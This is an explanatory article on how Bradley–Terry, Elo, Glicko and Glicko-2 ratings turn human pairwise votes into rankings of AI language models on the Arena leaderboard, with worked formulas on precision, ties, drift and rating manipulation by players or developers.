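# Can Elo and Glicko ratings rank AI models from human votes when the models keep changing?

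## What is being rated, and how do human votes become a rating?

A rating system turns the results of many two-sided contests into one number for each contestant. Chess federations have ranked players this way for decades. Since 2023, AI researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Someone who can't score an essay out of 100 can usually pick the better of two essays. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026, people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons to it, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

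Elo and Glicko, familiar from chess, revise a player's rating as results come in, since players improve and decline. Arena currently treats each model's strength as constant instead, and estimates all the strengths together. Which approach suits AI models depends on what the votes measure.

### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The site reveals their names only after the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the visitor cast them while the models were anonymous, which excludes votes from the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. After each vote the site draws a new pair, even within the same chat.

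*Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that Arena published under its earlier company name, LMArena, needs only three columns of data for a basic leaderboard: the first model, the second model and the winner of each comparison. It doesn't need the date or the prompt.

Each "model" in those columns is a name plus its settings. For instance, the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, with a rating of 1503 at a high reasoning setting and 1496 without that label. On that date Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so each pair would have only about 100 votes if votes were spread evenly. Raw win rates would also overrate any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore needs a way to combine results across pairs.

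### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. It assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess. They define the point, the unit of the scale, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Smaller leads mean much less than they seem to:

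| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Expected result of 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 507 to 493 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 529 to 471 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 640 to 360 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 909 to 91 |

To find the ratings, Arena works backwards from the votes. Any set of ratings gives each recorded vote a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. The best ratings are those that make the likelihood as large as possible. In logarithms, with w_AB for the number of votes that A won against B, the quantity to maximize is the sum, over all pairs, of

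w_AB · log P(A beats B) + w_BA · log P(B beats A)

At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the fit puts A 100 points ahead. If B does equally well against C, then A leads C by 200 points and should win 76% of votes against it, even though nobody has compared the two. Such indirect evidence allows a ranking to cover 427 models, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every pair.

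Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the Bradley–Terry model has one fewer free parameter than there are contestants, which here means 426 parameters to describe 90,951 win rates. It cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

Only the totals for each pair enter the sum, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings, and a vote from a model's first day counts as much as one from yesterday. This method, the fixed-skill fit, estimates Bradley–Terry strengths from all votes at once and holds each model's strength constant. Elo uses the same curve but adjusts the two models' ratings after every vote, so the order matters. Arena describes the fixed-skill fit and Elo as the batch and online forms of closely related statistical models. News reports often confuse the two. The Chinese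 technology site IT之家 still labels Arena's scores "ELO", although Arena replaced online Elo with the fixed-skill fit in 2023.

The calculation is a logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data, with +1 in the column of the first model, −1 in the column of the second and zeros elsewhere, and the fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. One unit on the natural-logarithm scale is about 174 points. Arena can add columns for anything else that sways voters, as it does for the style of an answer. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it added two more columns after finding two biases in votes from a new source: voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

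Ties need a rule because the Bradley–Terry model gives them no probability. The usual rule, described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), counts a tie as half a win for each side, so a "win rate" here means wins plus half the ties. The rule matters because ties are common. In mid-November 2026 the top model on the text leaderboard had 4,273 votes, of which 3,309 remained in the version that Arena computes without ties. Leaving ties out kept the top eight in the same order but widened the leader's margin over an early version of GPT-4 from 250 points to 363. Counting a tie as half a win works well enough for ordering models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the tie rule. Ameli and colleagues prefer to give ties their own probability. They found that the classical ways of doing this, which use one tie parameter for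 all pairs, missed Arena's tie counts by more than 10%, and that letting the parameter vary between pairs cut the error by two orders of magnitude.

Adding 1,000 to every rating leaves the differences between ratings, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so the votes cannot determine the overall level. Whoever runs the fit must set it, for example by making the average zero or by giving one model a fixed rating. In the sample output of LMArena's code, computed from an older batch of votes, the top model is rated 1124. The top model on the leaderboard of 22 November 2026 is rated 1527. The 403-point gap cannot be interpreted without a common reference, so comparisons over time need an anchor model that stays in the comparisons with unchanged weights and settings.

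### How precise is a rating?

Suppose a new model receives n votes, all against opponents of equal strength whose ratings are already well known. Its observed win rate then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, as with the share of heads in n tosses of a coin. To convert this into points, divide by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. The slope is (ln 10/400) · P(1 − P), which at even odds is 0.00144, so one extra point of rating adds 0.144 percentage points to the win rate. The result is

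standard error of a rating ≈ 347/√n points

The standard error is 15.5 points after 500 votes and about 5 after 4,800. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or 681/√n points after n votes, which is ±30 after 500 votes and ±10 after 4,800. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Lopsided pairings are less informative than even ones, so a model needs about three times as many votes for the same precision against an opponent 400 points weaker.

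The formula agrees well with Arena's published figures. The table's intervals and vote counts are those Arena gave in mid-November 2026, and its model names come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings.

| Model | Rating, 95% interval | Votes | 681/√n | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 10.4 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 4.7 | 1–3 |
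| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 6.0 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 5.4 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3.2 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 2.3 | 3–11 |

For models with many votes, the published interval is somewhat wider than the formula's, probably because the opponents' ratings are also estimates and many pairings are uneven. It can be narrower when a model has very few votes. On another of its boards, Arena gives ±25 for a model with 605 votes, where the formula gives ±28. Ties may explain this, since a tie between evenly matched models equals the expected score of one half and so adds no scatter.

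The last column of the table shows the uncertainty as Arena's range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. This rule is generous, because it can tie models whose intervals do not touch, such as Gemini 4 Carbon (1516 to 1536) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1501 to 1513), which could both be third.

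The newest scores are just as close. On 22 November the top five models scored 1527, 1520, 1512, 1512 and 1507. The leader's 7-point lead over second place gives it an expected win rate of 51%, and IT之家 noted that only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth. The top scores were even closer in early September, when IT之家 reported 1507 ± 5 for Claude Fable 5, 1505 ± 4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1504 ± 11 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had only 2,906 votes at the time. By the formula, establishing a 5-point lead at the 95% level takes about 37,000 votes for each of the two models, and a 2-point lead takes more than 230,000.

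These figures reflect only random variation in which votes arrive, with everything else about the comparison held constant. With gaps this small, a 5-point disturbance anywhere in the process is enough to reorder the top of the list.

### Four things that can change

The same name can refer to models with different weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator, grok-imagine-image, and gave the plain name to the latest version, so the plain name referred to different systems before and after the change. It can also be unclear whether a model's settings have changed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was rated 1518 on 18 November with the label "High" and 1512 four days later with the label "xHigh". Readers cannot tell from the labels whether the model ran differently or only its description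 had changed.

The prompt mix, or the share of each kind of request among the prompts people vote on, can change while every model stays the same. This moves ratings if models have different strengths. From March 2026 Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. Arena says they lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. On one day, Arena had Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of second place by 7 points overall but by just 1 point on software and IT prompts, which account for a third of all votes. The leader's interval is too wide for that difference to prove much, but it illustrates how more software prompts would shrink the lead without any change to either model.

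The voters can change too. In September 2025 Arena began discarding votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In its video rankings, members of a Discord community used to vote on clips that other people had requested. Since the rankings moved to Arena's own website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Finally, the set of models changes almost daily. Arena listed 422 text models on 18 November and 427 on 22 November. New models can push an existing model down the list without changing its rating. Claude Fable 5 lost 3 points between early September and late November, but it fell from first place to sixth because five new models entered above it.

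Elo and Glicko were designed for players whose skill changes. When a player's results differ from what the ratings predict, both systems adjust the player's rating. This makes sense in chess, where the rules and board stay the same and nobody votes on who won. On the public Arena, if a model's win rate against a certain rival falls from 55% to 52%, either model may have new weights, people may be asking for different things, or different people may be voting. A change in the set of models need not alter that win rate, but it can alter the votes that determine each rating and the reference that fixes the scale. NVIDIA's *Arena*, a tool for collecting human votes on pairs of model outputs, ranks models with Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko, while the public Arena treats each model's strength as constant. The question is which of these four changes (in individual models, requests, voters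 or the set of models) a method designed for changing players can track correctly, and which it would mistake for a change in the model.

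## How does Elo follow a player whose skill changes?

In 1959 the United States Chess Federation (USCF) asked Arpad Elo, a physics professor and eight-time Wisconsin chess champion, to improve its rating system. Under the existing system, a player could lose every game in a tournament and still gain points, according to ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003).

Elo's system had to cope with players who get better and worse. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) described a player's strength as "undergoing continual change from day to day". He likened rating it to measuring the position of a cork on choppy water with a metre stick that is itself waving in the wind, since a player's results depend on opponents whose form varies too. Ratings also had to be easy to calculate. By 1978 the USCF had about 50,000 members, most of its tournaments were weekend events of six rounds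 or fewer, and Elo had designed the arithmetic for pencil and paper. It was practical to update ratings using only the old ratings and the newest results, but hardly practical to refit everyone's rating to the full record of games after each weekend.

### The update

After each result, a player's rating changes from R to

R' = R + K(S − E)

S is the score, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, the win probability that the two current ratings imply. K, the K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating. If both players have the same K, one gains as many points as the other loses.

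On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard at 1527 and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth at 1507. If online Elo with K = 32 updated their ratings from then on, the 20-point lead would give Gemini an expected score of 0.529 against Claude. If Gemini wins the next vote between them, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.529) = 15.1 points. If they tie, it loses 0.9 points, because a tie scores 0.5, slightly less than expected. If it loses, it drops 16.9 points to 1510.1 and Claude rises to 1523.9, so a single vote reverses their order. Upsets move ratings further. A model that trails its opponent by 400 points gains 29 points for a win and drops only 3 for a loss.

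Chess federations usually add up S − E over a whole event or month before they adjust the rating. At the 1975 Hoogoven tournament in Wijk aan Zee, for example, Lajos Portisch, rated 2635, had an expected score of 9.66 from 15 games. He scored 10.5, so Elo calculated a gain of 8.4 points using K = 10.

In the 1970s the world federation, FIDE, used K = 10 for its masters, whose strength was fairly stable. The USCF used 32, because its events were short and its players varied more. The rules FIDE (2023) approved still follow this logic. K is 40 for newcomers until they complete 30 games, and for players under 18 rated below 2300. K is 20 for most other players and drops permanently to 10 once a player's rating reaches 2400.

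Elo took his expected scores from the normal distribution, and FIDE still uses his table. Its values differ only slightly from the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 92% in FIDE's table and 90.9% on the logistic curve.

### Why old results fade

The update looks like a rule of thumb, but with the logistic curve it is a standard method of statistical estimation. The log loss of a single vote is

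−[S · ln E + (1 − S) · ln(1 − E)]

which is large when the ratings gave the actual result a low probability. In the example above, the loss is 0.64 if Gemini wins and 0.75 if it loses. It is the vote's contribution to the log-likelihood in the fixed-skill fit, with the sign reversed.

To see how the loss on one vote depends on a rating, write q for ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576, so that the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is q · E(1 − E). Differentiating the loss and cancelling terms leaves

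slope of the loss = −q(S − E)

The quickest way to reduce the loss is therefore to move R in proportion to S − E, as Elo does. Each update is one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers by a small amount in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. The fixed-skill fit minimizes the loss over the whole record, whereas Elo takes one step to reduce the loss on the latest vote and then discards that vote. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that Elo's update matches gradient descent exactly only for the logistic curve. With Elo's original normal curve, the match is approximate.

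The size of the step determines how long a vote matters. Near even odds the curve is almost straight, and E ≈ ½ + (q/4)(R − R_opp), where R_opp is the opponent's rating. Substituting this into the update and collecting terms gives

R' ≈ (1 − λ) · R + λ · (R_opp ± 347), with λ = Kq/4

where the sign is plus for a win and minus for a loss, and a tie contributes R_opp alone. The new rating is a weighted average of the old rating and a very crude estimate from one vote. At the next vote the same thing happens again, so every earlier vote's weight shrinks by the factor 1 − λ. With K = 32, λ is 4.6%. A vote has lost half its weight after 15 further votes and more than 99% of it after 100.

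According to *Some comments on the Rating system*, in an older FIDE handbook, a rating "turns over" in about 75 games at K = 10 and 30 games at K = 25. These figures are close to 1/λ (69 and 28 games), the number of games after which the old rating has lost about 63% of its weight.

FIDE's current rules also cap K times the number of games in a month at 700. The formula suggests a reason for a cap near that level. When all of a month's games use the same starting rating, the month's update corrects a fraction K × games × q/4 of the rating error. That fraction reaches 100% when K × games is 695, and a larger product would overshoot.

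### What the regret bound promises

Seen as gradient descent, Elo comes with a guarantee that needs neither constant strengths nor a true Bradley–Terry model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, measure Elo by its regret: its total log loss, predicting each game before seeing the result, minus the total loss of the best single set of fixed ratings, chosen with the whole record in view. For N players and T games they show that

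regret / T ≤ C · √(N/T)

for some constant C. The proof applies a general theorem about gradient descent on convex losses, meaning losses shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms. The log loss is convex in the ratings. The theorem limits total regret to 1.5 · G · D · √T, where G is the greatest possible steepness of the loss and D is the greatest distance between two allowed sets of ratings. Here G is at most √2. The ratings in their experiments stayed within 5 natural-log units of zero, so they take D = 10√N, which makes C about 21.

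As votes accumulate, Elo's predictions become, on average, nearly as good as those of the best fixed ratings, or better. This holds for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an adversary. But the guarantee is weaker than it may appear, for several reasons.

Regret compares Elo's loss with that of the best set of ratings that never change. Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes against an unchanging opponent with an accurate rating, and then, halfway through the record, its win rate drops to 36%. This means its strength has fallen by 200 points. The best fixed rating for the model is halfway between its old and new strengths. It predicts 50% throughout, for an average loss of 0.693, while ratings that followed the change perfectly would have an average loss of 0.653. Elo could therefore miss the change entirely, predict 50% every time and still have no regret.

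The theorem also assumes a step that shrinks as votes come in, whereas an established chess player's K stays constant. Tang and colleagues use a step of √(N/t) at game t. For N = 427 models, the number on Arena's list, that corresponds to K = 174 at the 427th vote and about 1.2 after 9.2 million votes. Under this schedule, old votes no longer fade exponentially, and the rating of a model that changes late in the record adjusts slowly.

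By itself, the bound is also too large to support any claim about the order of the leading models. For 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, it allows an average regret of 0.14 per vote. First place led second by 7 points on 22 November, and misjudging the gap between two evenly matched models by that much adds only about 0.0002 to the loss on a vote between them. Actual regret may be far below the worst case.

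Ratings that predict well on average can still put players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues give an example of five players with a clear ranking from best to worst, where only certain pairs ever meet. Even with unlimited data, the ratings put the third-best player about 640 points above the second-best, who would win 60% of games between them. Those two never play each other, so the error does not worsen predictions of the games that are played. The fixed-skill fit makes the same error, because the example uses the ratings that both methods approach when strengths are constant and Elo's step shrinks to zero.

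### Speed against noise

How well Elo with a constant K tracks one player needs a separate calculation. Assume that the opponents are about equal to the player in strength, that their ratings are correct, and that there are no ties. Let e be the error in the player's rating, the rating minus the true strength. By the straight-line approximation above, each game changes the error to

e' = (1 − Kq/4) · e + K · (luck)

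where luck is the difference between the actual score and the true win probability. It averages zero and, at even odds, has a variance of ¼.

The first term gives the speed. If a player's strength suddenly changes, the resulting error shrinks on average by the factor 1 − Kq/4 per game. The second term adds fresh noise at every game. The noise settles where the amount added equals the amount that fades. If V is the variance of the error, this means V = (1 − Kq/4)² · V + K²/4. Leaving out a negligible squared term gives

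V = K/(2q)

The standard deviation of the noise is the square root of V. The last column of the table shows how many votes a fixed-skill fit would need for the same precision, using the standard error of 347/√n points.

| K | Games or votes to halve an error | Noise in points | Equivalent votes in a fixed-skill fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 59 | 35 |
| 32 | 15 | 53 | 43 |
| 20 | 24 | 42 | 69 |
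| 10 | 48 | 29 | 139 |
| 4 | 120 | 19 | 347 |
| 1 | 481 | 9.3 | 1,390 |
| 0.072 | 6,700 | 2.5 | 19,300 |

The noise scales with the square root of K and the delay with 1/K, so halving the noise makes the rating four times as slow to respond. More data does not help, and at K = 32 a model with a million votes has a rating about as precise as one fitted to 43 votes. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that, in general, the ratings settle into a stable spread of values, which narrows to a single point only as K approaches zero. Arena says its own online score "never converges" and calls this both the benefit and the drawback of the score.

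In practice, the opponents' ratings are noisy too. Szczecinski derives the same variance for a whole pool of players and checked it in a simulation of 30 players with constant strengths and random pairings. With an average K of 20, the formula predicts a variance of 1,740, and the simulation gave 1,762. With K = 60, it predicts 5,220, and the simulation gave 5,807, so the formula somewhat understates the noise when K is large.

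Ties reduce the noise, because a tie between equals is exactly the expected score. About 23% of the votes on Arena's top model in mid-November were ties, which would lower the noise in the table by about 12%. The effect is larger in elite chess. In Anatoly Karpov's 1974 match against Viktor Korchnoi, 19 of the 24 games were draws.

One could also keep a large K and publish the average of a model's successive ratings. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) derives how quickly such averages approach the models' true strengths if the strengths stay constant. But if a model's strength changes, a long average lags behind it, as a rating with a small K does.

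### Why chess can live with the noise

Elo's system sorts players into classes 200 points wide, from novices below 1200 to world championship contenders above 2600. Elo considered a rating precise enough if it had about a 95% probability of lying within half a class, or 100 points, of the true value. With K = 32 the probability is 94%, just short of this standard, and with K = 10 it is well above it. Ratings this precise are good enough to find a suitable opponent, set a tournament's entry limit or show a player's progress over several years.

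Elo ratings are also good enough for the forecasts Elo wanted. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points higher than Boris Spassky's. In the 20 games they played, Fischer's score corresponded to a lead of 90 points. Elo considered the 35-point difference well within the expected error. That difference is larger than the 26 points that separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November.

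Chess ratings also cannot reliably order players whose ratings are close. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(K/q), which is larger than that of either rating alone. Szczecinski suggests requiring a lead of at least this size, which gives about an 84% chance that the higher-rated player is stronger. For K = 10 the threshold is 42 points, or less if many games are drawn. Neighbours in the top 20 of FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart. This matters less in chess because a match decides the world title. AI leaderboards have no such match, and their readers take the order of the ratings as the result.

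With K = 4, the noise in the rating gap between two models is 26 points, as much as the distance from first place to tenth. If one model were truly 7 points stronger than another, online Elo would rank them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. With K = 0.072, this would fall to about 2%, but an error would take 6,700 votes to halve, the equivalent of 67 years for a chess player who plays 100 rated games a year.

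The best K depends on how much strength really changes. Suppose it wanders at random, with a standard deviation of σ points per game. A slow rating then lags behind, which adds 2σ²/(Kq) to the variance of its error. The total, K/(2q) + 2σ²/(Kq), is smallest when

K = 2σ

By this formula, K = 10 suits a player whose strength changes randomly by 5 points per game, which typically adds up to 50 points over 100 games. That is believable for a chess player. For an AI model, even K = 4 would imply a typical change of 200 points over 10,000 votes, while K = 0.072 would imply a change of under 4 points. If a model's strength is constant, σ is zero and the best K approaches zero as votes accumulate, so Elo approaches the fixed-skill fit.

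A K small enough for the top of the leaderboard corrects a new model's rating too slowly. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the mid-November ranking, had 4,273 votes. If it had entered 100 points below its true strength with K = 0.072, its rating would still have been 64 points too low after all those votes. New models need larger steps than established ones, which is why Glicko varies the step size with the uncertainty of each rating.

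## What do Glicko and related methods add to Elo?

Elo ratings can settle slowly when results are scarce. FIFA, the world football federation, uses a version of Elo to rate national teams, which play few matches. When Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's ranking, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not yet converged.

Mark Glickman, a statistician, invented Glicko in the mid-1990s. It stores a rating for each player, which estimates the player's strength, and a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of that estimate. If a player has a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 50, there is about a 95% probability that the player's true strength is between 1400 and 1600. The larger the deviation, the more a result changes the rating.

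Glicko grew out of *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (Glickman, 1993), which analysed professional football games and the 1988–89 chess World Cup. That analysis was too slow to repeat regularly for a whole chess federation, so *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) replaced it with a few formulas that need only one pass through the results.

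### How strengths change in Glicko

Glicko divides time into rating periods, such as months. Within a period, it treats every strength as constant and assumes that results follow the Bradley–Terry model. Between periods, each player's strength changes by a random amount:

strength in the next period = strength in this period + random step

Glicko models the change in a player's strength over each rating period as a random step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance c², the drift variance. The steps are independent, so their variances add. With c = 20 points a month, a player's strength typically moves by 20 points in a month and by √12 × 20 ≈ 69 points in a year. Because the mean is zero, improvement and decline are equally likely under the model, and old results become steadily less informative about current strength.

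Statisticians call this a state-space model. The state (here, the players' strengths) changes over time and can only be inferred from the data (here, the results).

### One update, step by step

At the start of a period, each player has a rating r and a deviation RD. Together they define a normal prior distribution for the player's strength, based on earlier results. A new player usually starts with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 350.

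The update first allows for uncertainty about the opponents. The correspondence chess federation ICCF (2025), whose own system extends Glicko, explains why: if an opponent has played only a few games, a result against them says little about one's own strength. Glicko reduces the weight of each game by a factor g, which depends on the deviation RD_j of opponent j:

g(RD_j) = 1 / √(1 + 3q² · RD_j² / π²), with q ≈ 0.00576 as before

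The expected score against an opponent rated r_j is then

E_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD_j) · (r − r_j)/400))

The factor g is 1 if the opponent's strength is known exactly, 0.99 at a rating deviation of 50 and 0.67 at 350. A 200-point lead over an opponent of known strength gives an expected score of 76%, but the same lead over a newcomer with a deviation of 350 gives only 68%, because the newcomer may be much stronger than the rating suggests. Elo has no such correction, but Szczecinski shows that its forecasts need one too, because noise in the ratings makes the gaps between players less informative than they look.

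Next, Glicko measures how much the period's games reveal:

1/d² = q² · Σ g(RD_j)² · E_j(1 − E_j)

The sum is over the player's games, and d is the standard error of an estimate from those games alone. For n games against evenly matched opponents of known strength, d is 347/√n, as in a fixed-skill fit.

The new deviation and rating combine the prior with the games:

RD'² = 1 / (1/RD² + 1/d²)

r' = r + q · RD'² · Σ g(RD_j) · (s_j − E_j)

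where s_j is the actual score. One divided by the variance is called the precision, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up.

Finally, the deviation grows to allow for changes in strength before the next period:

RD_next = √(RD'² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

Suppose a new model wins a single vote against an established one, and both have a rating of 1500.

| | New model | Established model |
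|---|---|---|
| Deviation before the vote | 350 | 50 |
| g, from the opponent's deviation | 0.988 | 0.669 |
| Expected score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q · RD'² | 354 | 14.3 |
| Change in rating | +175 | −4.8 |
| Deviation after the vote | 248 | 49.8 |

The new model gains 175 points and the established model loses fewer than 5. In Elo with the same K for both models, the gain and the loss would be equal. The established model would have lost 7 points if its opponent's deviation had also been 50.

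Elo is a special case of these formulas. If the opponents' strengths are known exactly, every g is 1, and the update becomes r' = r + K · Σ(s_j − E_j) with

K = q / (1/RD² + 1/d²)

Using a constant K therefore means assuming that the uncertainty about a player's rating never changes. For a single game, K equals q times the variance of the rating after the game, so FIDE's K values of 40, 20 and 10 correspond to rating deviations of about 83, 59 and 42 points.

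### Drift variance decides how fast the past fades

How much Glicko differs from a fixed-skill fit depends on the drift variance. We measure time in votes instead of months and let strength drift with variance ν² per vote. We assume, as before, that opponents are evenly matched and their strengths are known. Each vote then adds q²/4 to the precision.

If there is no drift, the precision simply accumulates. After n votes, the variance V of the model's strength satisfies

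1/V = 1/350² + n · q²/4

The starting deviation of 350 happens to carry almost exactly as much information as one vote, so V ≈ 4/(q²(n + 1)). Since K = qV, this gives

K ≈ 695/(n + 1)

With Elo's straight-line approximation, the latest vote's weight in the new rating, λ = Kq/4, is now 1/(n + 1), as in a running average, which weights all values equally. Without drift, Glicko therefore counts old and new votes equally, and its ratings approximate those of the fixed-skill fit.

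If strength does drift, each vote adds information and the drift removes some. The variance settles where the two balance:

1/V = 1/(V + ν²) + q²/4

Rearranging gives V(V + ν²) = 4ν²/q². As long as ν is much smaller than 347 points, ν² is negligible next to V, so

V ≈ 2ν/q and K ≈ 2ν

This is the same K that minimizes the error of online Elo when strength wanders at random. For an established model with a steady supply of votes, Glicko therefore behaves like Elo with a well-chosen K. Its advantage comes when a player is new, is returning after a break, or faces an opponent whose strength is uncertain.

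| Drift per vote, ν | Typical change in strength over 10,000 votes | K once settled | Deviation once settled | Votes to halve an error | Equivalent votes in a fixed-skill fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 69 |
| 1 point | 100 | 2 | 19 | 241 | 347 |
| 0.1 points | 10 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 2,410 | 3,470 |
| 0.01 points | 1 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 24,100 | 34,700 |
| 0 | 0 | falls as 695/n | falls as 347/√n | as many as already cast | all |

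Choosing between a dynamic rating and a fixed one therefore means choosing a drift variance, and setting it too low or too high makes the ratings less accurate. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, warn that without drift, a system's uncertainty eventually becomes so small that its ratings hardly change. If a model loses 100 points of strength after 10,000 votes, a driftless rating is still 50 points too high after another 10,000. With ν = 1, the error halves in 241 votes. But if the model's strength never changes, ν = 1 leaves a permanent error of about 13 points, whereas the error of a driftless rating falls to 3.5 points after 10,000 votes and continues to shrink.

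A leaderboard operator can estimate the drift from match results. *A state-space perspective on modelling and inference for online skill rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2024) describes how Glickman's 1999 method does this. The operator runs the system with different drift values, including zero, compares the predictions with the actual results, and keeps the value that predicts best. However, this procedure attributes any lasting change in win rates to the models, so new kinds of prompt could make the estimated drift too large even if every model stayed the same.

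Glicko's drift also depends on elapsed time rather than on the number of votes. Suppose a chess federation wants an inactive player's deviation to grow from 50 to 350 in 100 months. Then c² = (350² − 50²)/100 = 1,200, and c is about 35. After a year without games, the player's deviation is 130. That is sensible for a person, who may have studied or fallen out of practice. An AI model withdrawn from voting for a year would also reach 130, although its weights would be the same.

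With the same c, a model that receives 10,000 votes a month drifts by only 0.35 points per vote. Its K settles at about 0.7 and its deviation at 11 points. That is much more precise than a typical chess rating, but not precise enough to rank the top five models on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November, which were within 20 points of each other.

### Glicko-2 and sudden changes

In Glicko, a surprising result moves the rating but does not increase the deviation. The formula for the new deviation, RD', depends on the expected scores, the number of games and the opponents' deviations, but not on who won. If a player suddenly improves, their rating will therefore move towards the new level in small steps, while the published deviation remains too small.

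*Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) dealt with this by letting the drift variance itself change over time. Glickman applied the model to chess and the National Football League, and gave human cognitive development as another case in which ability can change abruptly. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) introduced the practical version, Glicko-2. It gives each player a third number, the volatility σ, which is the standard deviation of that player's random steps. In effect, σ² replaces the drift variance c² that all players shared.

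After each period, Glicko-2 estimates a new σ from the results, using an equation given in doc.surf's *glicko rating system*. Let Δ be the change in rating that the period's games would imply on their own. On average, Δ² should be about RD² + d² + σ², where the terms account for error in the old rating, luck and ordinary drift, respectively. The equation pushes σ up if Δ² is larger than this sum and down if it is smaller. A second term pulls σ back towards its previous value, more strongly when the constant τ is smaller.

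For example, suppose a model with a deviation of 50 wins 16 of 20 votes against opponents with the same rating. On their own, these votes put the model 208 points higher. Rating error and luck typically account for a Δ of about 92 points, so this is a surprising result. Glicko would raise the rating by 61 points. Glicko-2 would also raise the volatility, but not by much. With common settings, a starting σ of about 10 points and τ = 0.5, σ increases by only 0.3%. It takes a long series of surprises, or a much larger τ, to make a real difference to the size of the steps. (Glickman's website, *Glicko Ratings*, also notes that he corrected the procedure for computing σ in February 2012 to make it stable, so older code may be unreliable.)

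A well-known weakness of volatility is that players can gain by losing on purpose. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) describes how players of the mobile game Pokémon Go did this. A player first loses many games, until they are matched only with much weaker opponents, whom they can beat or lose to at will. The player then alternates wins and losses, which raises the volatility while the rating stays roughly level. Finally, the player wins a few games in a row, and the high volatility lifts the rating far above where it began.

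Ebtekar and Liu report the same trick at TopCoder, a programming contest site with a similar volatility measure. Their system, Elo-MMR, also allows larger rating changes for inconsistent players, but they prove that a better result in any past contest cannot lower a player's current rating. A smaller τ would make the trick slower in Glicko-2, but it would also make ratings respond more slowly to real improvement.

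Developers have an interest in their models' ratings. On a leaderboard that used Glicko-2, a developer able to swap the version behind a model's name could create the same pattern of losses and wins. Volatility can also rise without manipulation, because it responds to erratic results whatever their cause, including a batch of unusual prompts.

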